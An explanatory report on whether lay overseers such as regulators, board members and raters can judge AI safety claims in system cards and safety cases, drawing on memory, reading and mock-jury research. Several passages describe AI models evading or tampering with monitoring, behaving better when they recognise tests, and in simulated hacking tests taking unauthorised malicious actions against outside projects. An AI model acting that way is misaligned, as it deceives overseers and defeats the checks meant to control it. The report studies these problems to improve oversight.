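# How well people can judge technical AI safety claims, and how presentation changes their judgement

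## Who judges AI safety claims and what they are given to read

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish claims about how safe those systems are. A safety claim is a statement that a system will not cause a given harm, or that the risk is acceptably low, together with the evidence for it. Specialists write these claims, but many of the people who must accept, reject or question them have no technical training, such as legislators, board members, officials and workers paid to rate a model's answers. In this report, an "overseer" is anyone with the authority or duty to judge a safety claim.

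How often do overseers tell a well-supported claim from a badly supported one, and do they do better with a table, diagram, short summary or staged argument between two advisers than with pages of prose? Few researchers have run experiments on real AI safety claims. Most of the evidence comes from education, medicine, the courts and safety engineering, and some of it applies to AI better than the rest.

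### The overseers and their powers

Regulators have the strongest powers. The EU's AI Act sets rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT. The European Commission has enforced these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91, 92 and 93 of the Act, the Office can demand documentation, run its own evaluations of a model and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). Fines go up to €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine a company for refusing an information request (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

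A panel of 60 independent specialists advises the AI Office and the national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the Office's planned staffing inadequate.

California relies on companies to publish safety information. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations must publish a transparency report no later than the model's release. A company with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also publish a framework describing how it decides that a model has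 become dangerous and how it responds. Companies may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

California does not require anyone to approve a model before its release. Analysts at the California Assembly described the bill as a very light-touch approach that relies on transparency to ensure safety. The Attorney General can seek penalties for breaches, but readers have to decide whether the published evidence supports the company's conclusions, so the law's effectiveness depends on how well they judge that evidence.

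Some of those readers are legislators, who have to decide whether such laws go far enough. Others sit on company boards and have to decide whether to release a particular model. Members of the public also have a small formal role. They can file complaints with the AI Office about alleged infringements, and in California they can report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

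Paid raters typically judge an answer or a pair of answers, whereas a board member has to judge a whole system. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruits workers through data-work platforms to choose between model outputs, evaluate safety and attack the model to find weaknesses. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with stricter and looser safeguards, describes this arrangement. The company uses the raters' work to improve its models, so their mistakes also matter.

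### System cards, risk reports and safety cases

Overseers are most likely to encounter the system card, a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. In California, a system card counts as the transparency report if it contains the required information. The Mythos 5.1 system card covers seven areas, including help with biological weapons and the model's own welfare.

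In the card's executive summary, Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its makers' intentions, as "low rather than very low". The company attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents and refers readers to its Risk Report of August 2026. A risk report sets out the company's broader assessment of the dangers from its models, and each new card explains how the latest model changes that assessment. An overseer who wants the full reasoning behind the rating has to read both documents.

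Even then, it may be hard to tell what separates one rating from another. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that in the next card, from November 2026, Anthropic gathered a lot of data and then decided by feel whether the model had crossed a risk threshold. Thezvi thinks most of these decisions turn out well. But readers can't check a rating without knowing what result would have changed it.

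A safety case is a more demanding document that gives a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sets out how AI developers could do the same. A case needs objectives that define "safe enough", arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope that states the conditions under which the case holds. The developer must explain why its test results are sufficient, not just report them. The system is assumed to be unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

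The developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator then receives it. Lay overseers therefore usually read the case last and can rely on a reviewer's opinion. The case can still contain numbers that few board members have any feel for. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, for example, a risk is unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective, and that critics say they create false assurance.

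Martino Lena argues that developers' value judgements pass as technical findings. Better writing alone won't remove this difficulty. Her clearest example comes from OpenAI's tests of whether GPT-6 Astra *can* do dangerous things. The model sometimes refuses to try, which could mean either that it lacks the ability or that it won't use it. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which means it preferred to overestimate the danger. That choice is defensible, and OpenAI partly disclosed it, but a reader without training will still take it for a detail of method and not realise that OpenAI could have chosen differently. Martino Lena wants regulators to maintain a public list of the points at which developers make such choices, but she has not tested whether the list would help overseers judge better.

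### How long the reading takes

A 300-page document with 400 words on each page has 120,000 words. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary pace for an adult reading non-fiction silently, it takes eight hours and twenty minutes to read.

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 317 numbered pages, and its successor in September has 212. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is shorter, at 80 pages. The figure of 400 words a page is probably too high for these documents because they are full of headings, charts and tables, and 300 is likely closer.

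| System card | Numbered pages | Reading time at 400 words a page | Reading time at 300 words a page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 (Anthropic) | 317 | 8 h 48 min | 6 h 36 min |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 (OpenAI) | 80 | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 40 min |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 (Anthropic) | 212 | 5 h 53 min | 4 h 25 min |

The three cards appeared within about three months and together take between 12 hours 41 minutes and 16 hours 55 minutes to read. An overseer can skip some of this, such as the September card's five pages of contents and its closing list of blocked web addresses. But 240 words a minute is a pace for ordinary prose, and an unfamiliar statistical argument takes longer to follow.

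The text may also change after the overseer has read it. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. Six days later it expanded the passage on the limits of its alignment tests, adding the caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Developers know that few people will read everything, so they put summaries at the front. Anthropic's September card opens with a summary of about four pages, and OpenAI begins the Astra card with the seven "most important things to know". Developers decide what goes into these summaries, which may be the only evidence a busy overseer reads.

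### A claim about monitoring

Suppose a developer states that "the model is unlikely to tamper with its monitoring". Monitoring here means the software and staff that watch what the model does and can stop it. The developer ran 300 tests in which the model had an opportunity to disable or mislead the monitor, and it never did. An expert reviewed the tests and agreed with the conclusion. Further down, the developer adds the caveat that the model may be able to recognise when it is in a test.

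All of this is easy to read, but to judge it an overseer has to see that the caveat applies to all 300 results at once. If the model behaves well only when it detects a test, 300 clean tests reveal little about its behaviour in real use, and another 3,000 of the same kind would add little more. Even 300 perfectly realistic tests would leave room for a small failure rate. The expert's agreement adds less than it seems to if the expert looked at the same tests and had no way to overcome the problem. The claim also gives no probability for "unlikely".

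Judging these claims can have legal consequences. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Real claims look much like the invented one. On the launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. The system card includes a less favourable result from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left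 on by accident. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions, such as attacking outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The two tests differ, so their results do not contradict each other, but someone who read only the launch page would see the 0% figure and not the Institute's results.

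There is also evidence for the caveat about recognising tests. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with both models and searched their written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. It found such signs in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's. On tasks where neither model showed these signs, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. This is some evidence that the improvement is genuine, but it is not conclusive, because a model can suspect a test without writing so. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models voice suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and that the company acknowledges this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

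Suspicion can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model may act carelessly because it believes that nothing in the simulation is real, and the UK Institute could not tell how far this explained Astra's attacks. An overseer who has learned to distrust clean results would therefore have to doubt alarming ones too.

### Recall, comprehension, discrimination and calibration

Researchers who ask whether a format "works" may be measuring any of four outcomes, and a format can improve one of them without changing the others.

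Recall is remembering what the document said. A reader with good recall can report the next day that there were 300 tests and no failures. Comprehension is understanding what the document means. A reader with good comprehension can explain why the evidence is weaker if the model recognises tests. Discrimination is the ability to tell sound claims from unsound ones. An experimenter might measure it by writing an otherwise identical version of the monitoring claim with a hidden flaw, such as 300 tests in which the model had no means of reaching the monitor, and checking whether readers accept the flawed version less often than the sound one. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated reader is 80% sure of each of a set of judgements, about 80% of them are right.

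Discrimination matters most for oversight, but it is the hardest of the four to measure because somebody has to know which claims are sound. This is easy when the flaws were planted, but for a real claim about a new model, the answer may not be known for years, if ever. A claim can also be true without being sound. For example, a model may not interfere with its monitoring, even though the developer's tests gave no good reason to think so.

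A new format can make readers trust claims more without helping them tell sound claims from unsound ones. Suppose readers judge 100 sound and 100 unsound claims. With plain prose they accept 60% of the sound claims and 40% of the unsound ones. With a new format they accept 80% and 60%. If the experimenters report only the acceptance rates for sound claims, the new format looks like a success. But the gap between sound and unsound claims is 20 percentage points with both formats, and readers make 120 correct decisions out of 200 with both (60 sound claims accepted and 60 unsound ones rejected with prose, 80 accepted and 40 rejected with the new format).

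The mix of claims can hide this. If 180 of the 200 claims are sound, the same change in acceptance raises the number of correct decisions from 120 to 152, but it also raises the number of unsound claims accepted from 8 to 12. Overall accuracy is a poor guide unless the experimenters also report the two acceptance rates separately. Some prefer a statistic called d′ (d-prime), which converts each rate to a position on a bell curve before subtracting one from the other. The format in the example raises d′ slightly, from 0.51 to 0.59, because the conversion stretches differences near 0% and 100%, but the shift towards accepting every claim is much larger.

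For confidence, a common measure is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. Each reader states a probability *p* that a claim is sound. The outcome *o* is 1 if the claim is sound and 0 if it isn't. The score is the average of the squared differences over all *N* claims:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible, and confident mistakes raise the score much more than confident correct answers do. A reader who gives a claim a 90% chance of being sound scores 0.01 if it is sound and 0.81 if it is not.

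A reader who answers 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25, whether or not the claims are sound. If half the claims are sound, this reader is perfectly calibrated, but the answers don't help separate sound claims from unsound ones. A reader who picks the right side 70% of the time but is always 95% confident scores 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95², or about 0.27, which is worse. The same choices made with 70% confidence would score 0.21. A Brier score can therefore improve because readers judge claims better or only because they are less confident, and telling which requires the acceptance rates for sound and unsound claims.

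## What theories of memory and reading predict

To judge the invented claim about monitoring, a reader has to think about the 300 results, the caveat and the expert's opinion at the same time. Psychologists use the term "working memory" for the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. Most explanations of why one format might work better than another are based on the limits of this store.

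### Working memory and chunks

In *The Magical Number Seven*, Miller (1956) reviewed experiments in which people heard a list once and repeated it back. They could repeat about nine binary digits, seven or eight ordinary digits, or five one-syllable words picked at random from a thousand. A random word carries far more information than a binary digit, so the limit seemed to depend mainly on the number of items, which Miller called chunks, and much less on how much information each one contained. The number seven also appeared in experiments on quite different abilities, which Miller suspected was a coincidence.

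*The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2000) argued that the true limit of short-term memory is three to five chunks, about four on average. People reach seven by grouping items or silently repeating them, so Cowan relied on experiments that make both difficult. The number still varies with the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, a 2019 paper, cites spans of about eight digits, six concrete words, four or five colours, and only one or two shaded cubes. Psychologists disagree about why the limit exists, but all their estimates of it are small.

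Cowan defines a chunk as a group of concepts with strong associations to one another and much weaker ones to the other chunks in use. For example, the letters F B I C B S I B M I R S are twelve separate items to someone who doesn't know American institutions, but only four chunks to someone who recognises the FBI, CBS, IBM and the IRS.

Expertise works in much the same way. In Miller's example, a person learning telegraph code first hears each dot and dash separately, then letters, then words and whole phrases. Miller also describes how the psychologist Sidney Smith practised translating groups of ones and zeros into single numbers until he could repeat about 40 ones and zeros after one hearing.

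Skill at remembering one kind of material doesn't carry over to others. Live Science's *Mind's Limit Found* describes a man who could repeat up to 80 digits but did no better than anyone else with words. A board member who can take in a balance sheet at a glance probably can't do the same with an AI model's test results.

An overseer with the document in hand can judge a claim that involves more than four chunks, because they can look again and refill their memory. For this reason, Cowan excluded experiments in which the material stayed in view. Looking again takes time, though, and the overseer has to know what to look for.

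### Counting interacting elements

The educational psychologist John Sweller and his colleagues built cognitive load theory on these limits. Cognitive load is the demand that a task puts on working memory. It depends less on the amount of material than on how many parts of it a person must consider at once. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, call these parts interacting elements. Learning the symbols of the periodic table is difficult because there are so many, but the load is low because a student can learn the symbol for sodium without thinking about the one for chlorine.

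Solving 3*x* = 9 involves less material but a higher load. Chen and colleagues count 15 elements for a novice, one for each symbol in the three lines of the solution: four in 3*x* = 9, eight in 3*x*/3 = 9/3, and three in *x* = 3. None of the lines makes sense without the others. Someone who knows algebra can treat the problem and its solution as one element.

The same method gives about ten elements in the monitoring claim for a novice and four for a specialist in testing AI models.

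| One element for a specialist | Separate elements for a novice |
|---|---|
| The safety claim | The model is unlikely to tamper with its monitoring; the claim is about real use, not tests |
| A clean test result | There were 300 tests; the model could have tampered in each; it never did |
| The problem of test recognition | The model may recognise a test; a model that does so may behave better than usual; this doubt applies to all 300 results |
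| A review that adds no new evidence | An expert agreed; the expert may have seen only the same tests |

The count is rough, and another analyst might divide the statements differently and get eight or twelve. But ten is more than most people can hold in mind, while four is about the average capacity Cowan reports. The specialist has met the problem of test recognition before and remembers it together with its consequence, whereas the novice has to work out the consequence while keeping the other elements in mind.

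Four of the novice's ten elements are missing from the developer's text: that the claim is about real use, that a model may behave better when it recognises a test, that this affects every result, and that the expert may have had no other evidence. Shorter words and sentences would therefore not be enough, because the writer or the reader would still have to supply the missing steps.

### When layout and explanation help

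Cognitive load theorists distinguish between intrinsic load, which comes from the subject itself, and extraneous load, which comes from the way a document presents it. The two add up, so a bad layout that does little harm when the subject is simple can overload the reader when the subject is already demanding.

One source of extraneous load is the split-attention effect. People learn less when they have to combine information from separate places, because they must remember one piece while they look for the other. System cards often separate information that readers need to combine. For example, the reasoning behind Anthropic's "low rather than very low" rating is in a separate Risk Report, and the caveat to the monitoring claim comes some way below the results it weakens.

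People can also learn less when a document gives them the same information twice, for example by describing in words a diagram they already understand. This is called the redundancy effect, and it happens because people spend effort reading both versions and relating one to the other.

*The Expertise Reversal Effect is a Variant of the More General Element Interactivity Effect*, by Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller (2017), reviews experiments on the split-attention and redundancy effects. Sweller and Paul Chandler found both effects in students learning to use computer programs, but only when the material had many interacting elements. Moving a caveat next to its result should therefore matter for the monitoring claim, but not for an isolated fact such as a model's release date.

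Whether an explanation is redundant depends on the reader. In one set of experiments in the review, technical apprentices studied engineering diagrams either alone or with explanatory text. As novices, they did better with the text. After training, the advantage of the text shrank and the diagrams alone became more effective. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect, in which help that novices need can hinder experts.

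Other researchers have found the same pattern with Shakespeare and statistics. Readers who knew little about Shakespeare did better when modern explanations appeared line by line within the play, while Shakespeare experts did better with the explanations in footnotes. Statistics students with little expertise learned more from worked examples that included the supporting arguments, while those with more expertise learned more from producing such arguments themselves.

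A document that suits a technical reviewer may therefore be wrong for a board member. If a developer tests a new layout on its own engineers, the layout could even have the opposite effect on lay overseers.

Most of these experiments measured how well students learned a subject, not whether they could reject a bad argument. A better layout gives overseers more capacity to check whether the evidence supports the claim, but they may not use it for that.

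### Keeping the gist and losing the links

*Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production* (Kintsch and van Dijk, 1978) proposes an explanation of which statements readers keep when they can't keep them all. On this account, readers break a text into small units of meaning, called propositions, and process roughly a sentence at a time. They hold a few propositions in working memory while they read the next sentence. If the new sentence mentions something that one of those propositions also mentions, the reader connects the two almost without effort. Otherwise the reader has to search back for a connection or infer one from general knowledge, both of which are hard work. A reader who does neither ends up with separate clusters of statements.

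A proposition has another chance of entering long-term memory each time the reader processes it. If the chance of recalling it later is *p* for each round of processing, the chance after *k* rounds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each round of processing gives a statement a 10% chance of being recalled later, a statement that stays in working memory for five rounds has a 41% chance. Readers tend to hold on to statements that connect to many others, which would explain why people recall the main statements of a text two or three times as often as the minor ones.

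Readers condense a text into its gist by dropping some statements, replacing others with a generalisation, or merging several into one larger event. They can drop any statement they don't need for interpreting a later one, so they may well drop a caveat at the end of a passage, because nothing after it depends on it. The monitoring claim could then shrink to "300 tests, no tampering, and an expert agreed".

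Kintsch and van Dijk tested their account on students who read a 1,300-word report of a study on whether police gave more traffic tickets to drivers with Black Panther stickers on their cars. Of these students, 31 wrote down what they remembered right after reading, another 32 did so after a month, and another 24 after three months. Kintsch and van Dijk fitted their equations to what the students recalled of the opening paragraph. The estimated chance of reproducing a detail, for each round of processing, was about 10% right after reading and 2% after three months. For a point that belonged to the gist, the chances were 39% and 32%.

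Immediately after reading, 72% of what the students wrote reproduced the text. After three months only 48% did, and the share they had reconstructed from general knowledge had almost doubled. Yet only about 1% of what they wrote was wrong.

Rebuilding an argument in this way is riskier than rebuilding a familiar story. Someone who remembers that Peter went to Paris by train can safely add that he went to the station and bought a ticket, because it is still much the same story. But an overseer who has forgotten how the caveat affects the tests may assume the usual connection, that clean tests support a safety claim. The argument is then stronger than the one the developer made, and the overseer has filled in the link they were supposed to judge. Kintsch and van Dijk did not compare stories with arguments, so this is an inference from their account.

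Readers may not notice that they have missed a link. Every sentence of the monitoring claim is about the same AI model, so each seems to follow from the last. Kintsch and van Dijk point out that a shared subject isn't enough to make a text coherent. A text could say that John was born in London, was ill yesterday and now smokes a pipe, but these facts are unrelated. Similarly, a reader can read about the 300 tests and then about the model's ability to recognise tests without seeing that this ability undermines the tests.

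Some evidence suggests that people forget how things are connected more easily than they forget the things themselves. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, asked people to remember lists of words and then tested them on one word from each list. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but mostly by choosing another word from the same list. They remembered which words had appeared but lost track of where each one belonged. Remembering a word list for a few seconds is much simpler than following an argument, but an overseer could similarly remember the tests, the caveat and the expert while forgetting how they relate.

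What readers remember also depends on why they are reading. Kintsch and van Dijk give the example of someone who reads a review to decide whether to see a play and looks only for the qualities that matter to them. In another experiment, 30 students read just the opening paragraph of the traffic-ticket report, without knowing that it came from a research report. They recalled details and main points at about the same rate. Kintsch and van Dijk attribute this to the students being unable to pick out the main points without knowing what kind of text it was. Overseers who have never seen a safety case may have the same difficulty.

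The evidence for this account was thin at first. Kintsch and van Dijk fitted it to one paragraph of one text, and wrote that their tests fell far short of a serious evaluation. They assumed that readers keep four propositions in working memory. Assuming one, two or three fitted the data almost as well, but assuming ten did not. The broad distinction between the local links among statements and the overall structure of a text has lasted better than the details, and Kintsch and Rawson still use it in a later review of reading research.

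If readers lose track of how the statements in an argument connect, one remedy is to draw the connections. An argument map puts each statement in a box and uses arrows to show which statements support or oppose others. *The Evaluation of Argument Mapping as a Learning Tool* (Dwyer, 2011) tested whether students learn more from these maps than from prose.

### Matching the format to the question

In 1991 the information systems researcher Iris Vessey proposed the theory of cognitive fit, which holds that a format helps when its structure matches the question the reader has to answer. TheorizeIt's *Cognitive fit theory* quotes her explanation that the reader then doesn't have to convert the information into another form before using it. A graph suits questions about patterns, such as whether a quantity is rising, while a table suits questions about exact values.

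In *Cognitive Fit*, Vessey and Galletta (1991) tested the theory with a graph and a table of the same data. *Decision making with visualizations* reproduces their examples, which show deposits and withdrawals over a year. Vessey and Galletta advise designers to work out what people need to do with the information before choosing how to present it.

The theory has had mixed success with more complicated data. In *Presentation of Multiattribute Data*, Umananth and Vessey (1991) gave people information with several attributes to consider together. When there was more information, people did about equally well with graphs and tables, but better with schematic faces, which are simple drawings whose features change with the numbers.

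The best format for an overseer would depend on the question. A table would suit the question of how often GPT-6 Astra attacked outside projects under each set of instructions in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. A graph would suit the question of whether such behaviour is becoming rarer from one model to the next. Neither would help much in deciding whether a caveat undermines a result, because that question is about how statements depend on one another. An argument map seems better suited to it, but can show only the objections that its author thought of and chose to include.

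Vessey and Galletta suggested extending their theory to more complex problems. Researchers who do so need to specify in advance which format fits which question. If they decide afterwards that the format that performed best was the one that fitted, no result could count against the theory.

### Words and pictures

In his dual coding theory, set out in 1971, the psychologist Allan Paivio proposed that people remember words and images using separate but connected systems. Someone who reads about a monitor and also sees a picture of it should remember it better because they have two ways to recall it. Abstract ideas benefit less because they are hard to picture. An illustrator can easily draw a monitor watching a model, but not the possibility that 300 results share one weakness.

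Some experiments on cognitive load fit the idea of separate systems. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller describe a study in which people learned to read wiring diagrams and tables. They did better when they heard the instructions, which left their eyes free for the diagram, than when they read them, but only when the material had many interacting elements.

It is less clear how much more information readers can hold in mind when a picture accompanies the text. *The value of a simple theory of working memory*, an article in the British Psychological Society's magazine, contrasts models that have separate stores for different kinds of information with Cowan's view that attention can hold only three to five things of any kind. If Cowan is right, a reader relating a picture to a paragraph uses the same small capacity for both.

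Dual coding favours giving people words and pictures together, which also seems to conflict with the redundancy effect. The experiments with apprentices suggest that which one applies depends on whether people can understand the picture alone. Words helped while the apprentices couldn't understand the diagrams without them, and stopped helping once they could. Even where a picture improves memory, an overseer may remember an unsound claim more vividly without being more likely to reject it.

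### Criticisms of cognitive load theory

Critics of cognitive load theory object that researchers have no good way to measure load separately from performance. If people do badly with a format, a researcher can blame high load and then cite the bad results as evidence that the load was high. That explanation would fit any outcome. Many researchers instead ask people to rate their own mental effort, but a single rating doesn't show how much of the effort came from the subject matter and how much from the layout.

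Chen and colleagues propose estimating the load from the material and the reader's knowledge. Researchers can count the elements in the material, then use a teacher's judgement or a knowledge test to estimate how many of them a reader will treat as one. Doing this before the experiment avoids the circular reasoning.

This answers only part of the objection, because the count depends heavily on the analyst's judgement, as the monitoring claim shows. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller also acknowledge that some mental work is difficult to break down into elements, including drawing inferences and connecting new information with what one already knows, and overseers need to do a lot of both.

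A better defence of the theory is that it predicts more than "simple documents are easier". It also predicts that layout will stop mattering when the elements don't interact, and that help for novices will lose its value as they learn, and experiments have found both. However, researchers count a result as expertise reversal whether a format's advantage shrinks, disappears or reverses, which makes the theory harder to refute.

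Critics have also criticized the older view that teaching can't change intrinsic load. Chen and colleagues now describe the load as fixed only for a given learner and given material, so it falls if the learner gains knowledge or the material changes. A writer summarizing a safety claim can lower the load by moving a caveat closer to the results or by leaving it out, but leaving it out changes the claim the overseer is judging.

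### Predictions that experiments can test

Researchers developed these theories mainly to explain memory, learning and problem solving. Applied to discrimination between sound and unsound claims, they suggest several predictions that could turn out to be wrong:

- Lay readers will discriminate better if a caveat stands next to the result it weakens and the text spells out the connection. The gain will be small for claims with few interacting elements.
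- Specialists will benefit less than lay readers from the same explanations, and may do worse with them.
- When readers no longer have the document, they will forget caveats faster than conclusions and become more willing to accept unsound claims.
- Readers will keep more of the caveats if someone asks them beforehand to look for weaknesses in the evidence.
- The best format will depend on the question. Tables will help most with exact values, graphs with trends, and argument maps with what depends on what.
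- Pictures will improve recall more than discrimination, unless they show how the evidence bears on the claim.

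## Experiments on how lay people weigh expert evidence

Jurors without scientific training had to judge technical evidence long before AI regulators did. They hear an expert describe a study and must decide how much it proves. Psychologists test how well people do this by having mock jurors read or hear an invented trial and give a verdict. Because the psychologists write the expert's study themselves, they can plant flaws in it and directly measure how well mock jurors tell flawed studies from sound ones.

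### Which flaws jurors notice

McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2008), in *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias*, gave 248 adults eligible for jury service a summary of a case about a hostile workplace. An expert for the plaintiff described an experiment on whether sexualised advertisements change how men behave towards women. In the sound version, some men saw sexualised advertisements and others saw ordinary ones, and a woman who didn't know which they had seen then interviewed them. Other jurors read a version with one of these flaws:

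- **Missing control group:** all the men saw sexualised advertisements, so there was nobody to compare them with.
- **Confound:** one woman interviewed the men who had seen sexualised advertisements and another interviewed the rest, so any difference might have come from the interviewers.
- **Experimenter bias:** the interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen and might have treated the men differently.

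A missing control group was the only flaw that led jurors to rate the evidence and the expert lower than in the sound version. None of the flaws changed their verdicts.

In a later experiment, 223 adults in southern California read about a child abuse case in which the defence expert had studied whether suggestive questions distort children's memories. Versions of the expert's study contained the same flaws as in the earlier experiment. Again, only the missing control group lowered the ratings of the evidence. The effect was small, with the version of the study accounting for about 5% of the variation in the jurors' ratings taken together. The experiment had an 88% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a small reaction to the other flaws.

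Most of these jurors knew what the researcher had done but did not see why it mattered. When asked to choose between two descriptions of the study, 93% of those who read the version without a control group chose correctly, as did 86% of those who read the confounded version and 90% of those who read the version with a biased interviewer. An overseer could likewise report accurately that a model may recognise when it is being tested, and still give 300 clean test results their full weight.

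Judges and attorneys did no better at telling sound studies from flawed ones. When Kovera and McAuliff asked judges whether they would admit the expert's testimony in the workplace case, 17% would have admitted it when the study was sound, 11% when it had no control group, 17% when it was confounded and 24% when it had a biased interviewer. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera reports that 95% of attorneys would have asked the court to exclude the testimony, regardless of the study's quality. They questioned the methods of the sound study as often as those of the flawed ones.

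Judges also seem to overestimate how well they understand scientific evidence. In a survey covering three states, nearly 80% said that expert testimony was rarely too technical for them. In a national survey, only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to disproof, and 4% understood what an error rate is, although the Supreme Court had told judges to consider both. Legislators and board members are also used to weighing evidence, but these results give little reason to think that such experience is enough to judge technical claims.

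Lay people notice the size of a study. Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026), in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, gave short criminal cases to four groups of about 90 people, two of lay people and two of people with doctorates. Each case came with a summary of a memory study that favoured the suspect. In one lay group, confidence in the findings averaged 68 on a 100-point scale when the study had about 1,000 participants and 53 when it had about ten. In the other lay group, the averages were 65 and 54.

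Other signs of quality had no effect on lay readers. They gave an average of 60 whether or not the researchers had preregistered the study, meaning they had publicly committed to their methods in advance. They trusted replications and meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, no more than a single new study. Readers with doctorates trusted replications and meta-analyses somewhat more. All participants had passed a test on a glossary that explained these terms, so they had at least seen the definitions. Ignoring preregistration isn't clearly a mistake, though, because Wiechert and colleagues cite evidence that preregistered studies don't necessarily replicate better.

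Paying attention to numbers could mislead someone judging the monitoring claim. A reader who trusts big studies would probably find 3,000 tests more convincing than 300, even if the model recognised all of them as tests.

None of these features, including the number of participants, changed how guilty readers thought the suspect was. Readers' confidence in the research was almost unrelated to their judgements of guilt. An overseer may therefore see that evidence is weak and still make the same decision they would have made on strong evidence.

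### Cross-examination, opposing experts and instructions

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court made judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of trials. The justices expected cross-examination, opposing evidence and the judge's instructions to protect jurors from any that got through.

According to the Association for Psychological Science, cross-examination about a study's methods made jurors more aware of a missing control group, the flaw they find easiest to spot. It did not help when the study measured something other than what it claimed to measure, or when it used an unreliable test.

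Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* summarises experiments by Chorn and Kovera in which an expert had tested a child's intelligence. The 192 mock jurors heard a cross-examination that either did or didn't address the quality of the test. In some versions the expert admitted that the result could be invalid because she had expected certain children to do badly. The jurors still did not distinguish good testing from bad. Explaining how a flaw affects the conclusion was not enough here, although theories of reading suggest it should help.

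It worked better in *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017), which divided 192 students into 32 juries for a case about whether workplace chemicals had caused a man's cancer. One expert described a sound experiment on rats. The other described an experiment with no control group, unrealistic doses and no peer review. Lawyers attacked both experts over their credentials and fees, and half the juries also heard an attack on the weak experiment's methods. The jurors rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6, before and after discussing the case.

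| What the jurors heard | When they rated the experts | Sound expert | Weak expert | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on credentials and fees only | Before discussion | 4.64 | 4.88 | −0.24 |
| Attacks on credentials and fees only | After discussion | 4.76 | 4.36 | 0.40 |
| Attack on methods as well | Before discussion | 4.52 | 4.45 | 0.07 |
| Attack on methods as well | After discussion | 5.07 | 3.52 | 1.55 |

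The attack on methods made little difference to these ratings until the jurors talked to each other. Its effect on verdicts is less clear. On a 22-point scale combining verdict and confidence, jurors who heard the attack averaged about one point higher, both before and after discussion. The estimated effect was about four points in a statistical model that allowed for differences between juries and between jurors. Even so, only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that the sound experiment supported.

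Opposing experts often make jurors doubt the experts on both sides. Levett and Kovera gave mock jurors a defence expert whose study was either sound or flawed, and let some of them hear a prosecution expert as well. Jurors who heard the prosecution expert convicted more often, regardless of whether the defence expert's study was sound or whether the prosecution expert discussed its methods. Legal psychologists call this effect scepticism, and distinguish it from sensitivity, their word for discrimination between sound and flawed evidence. The distinction matters just as much in experiments with opposing AI advisers.

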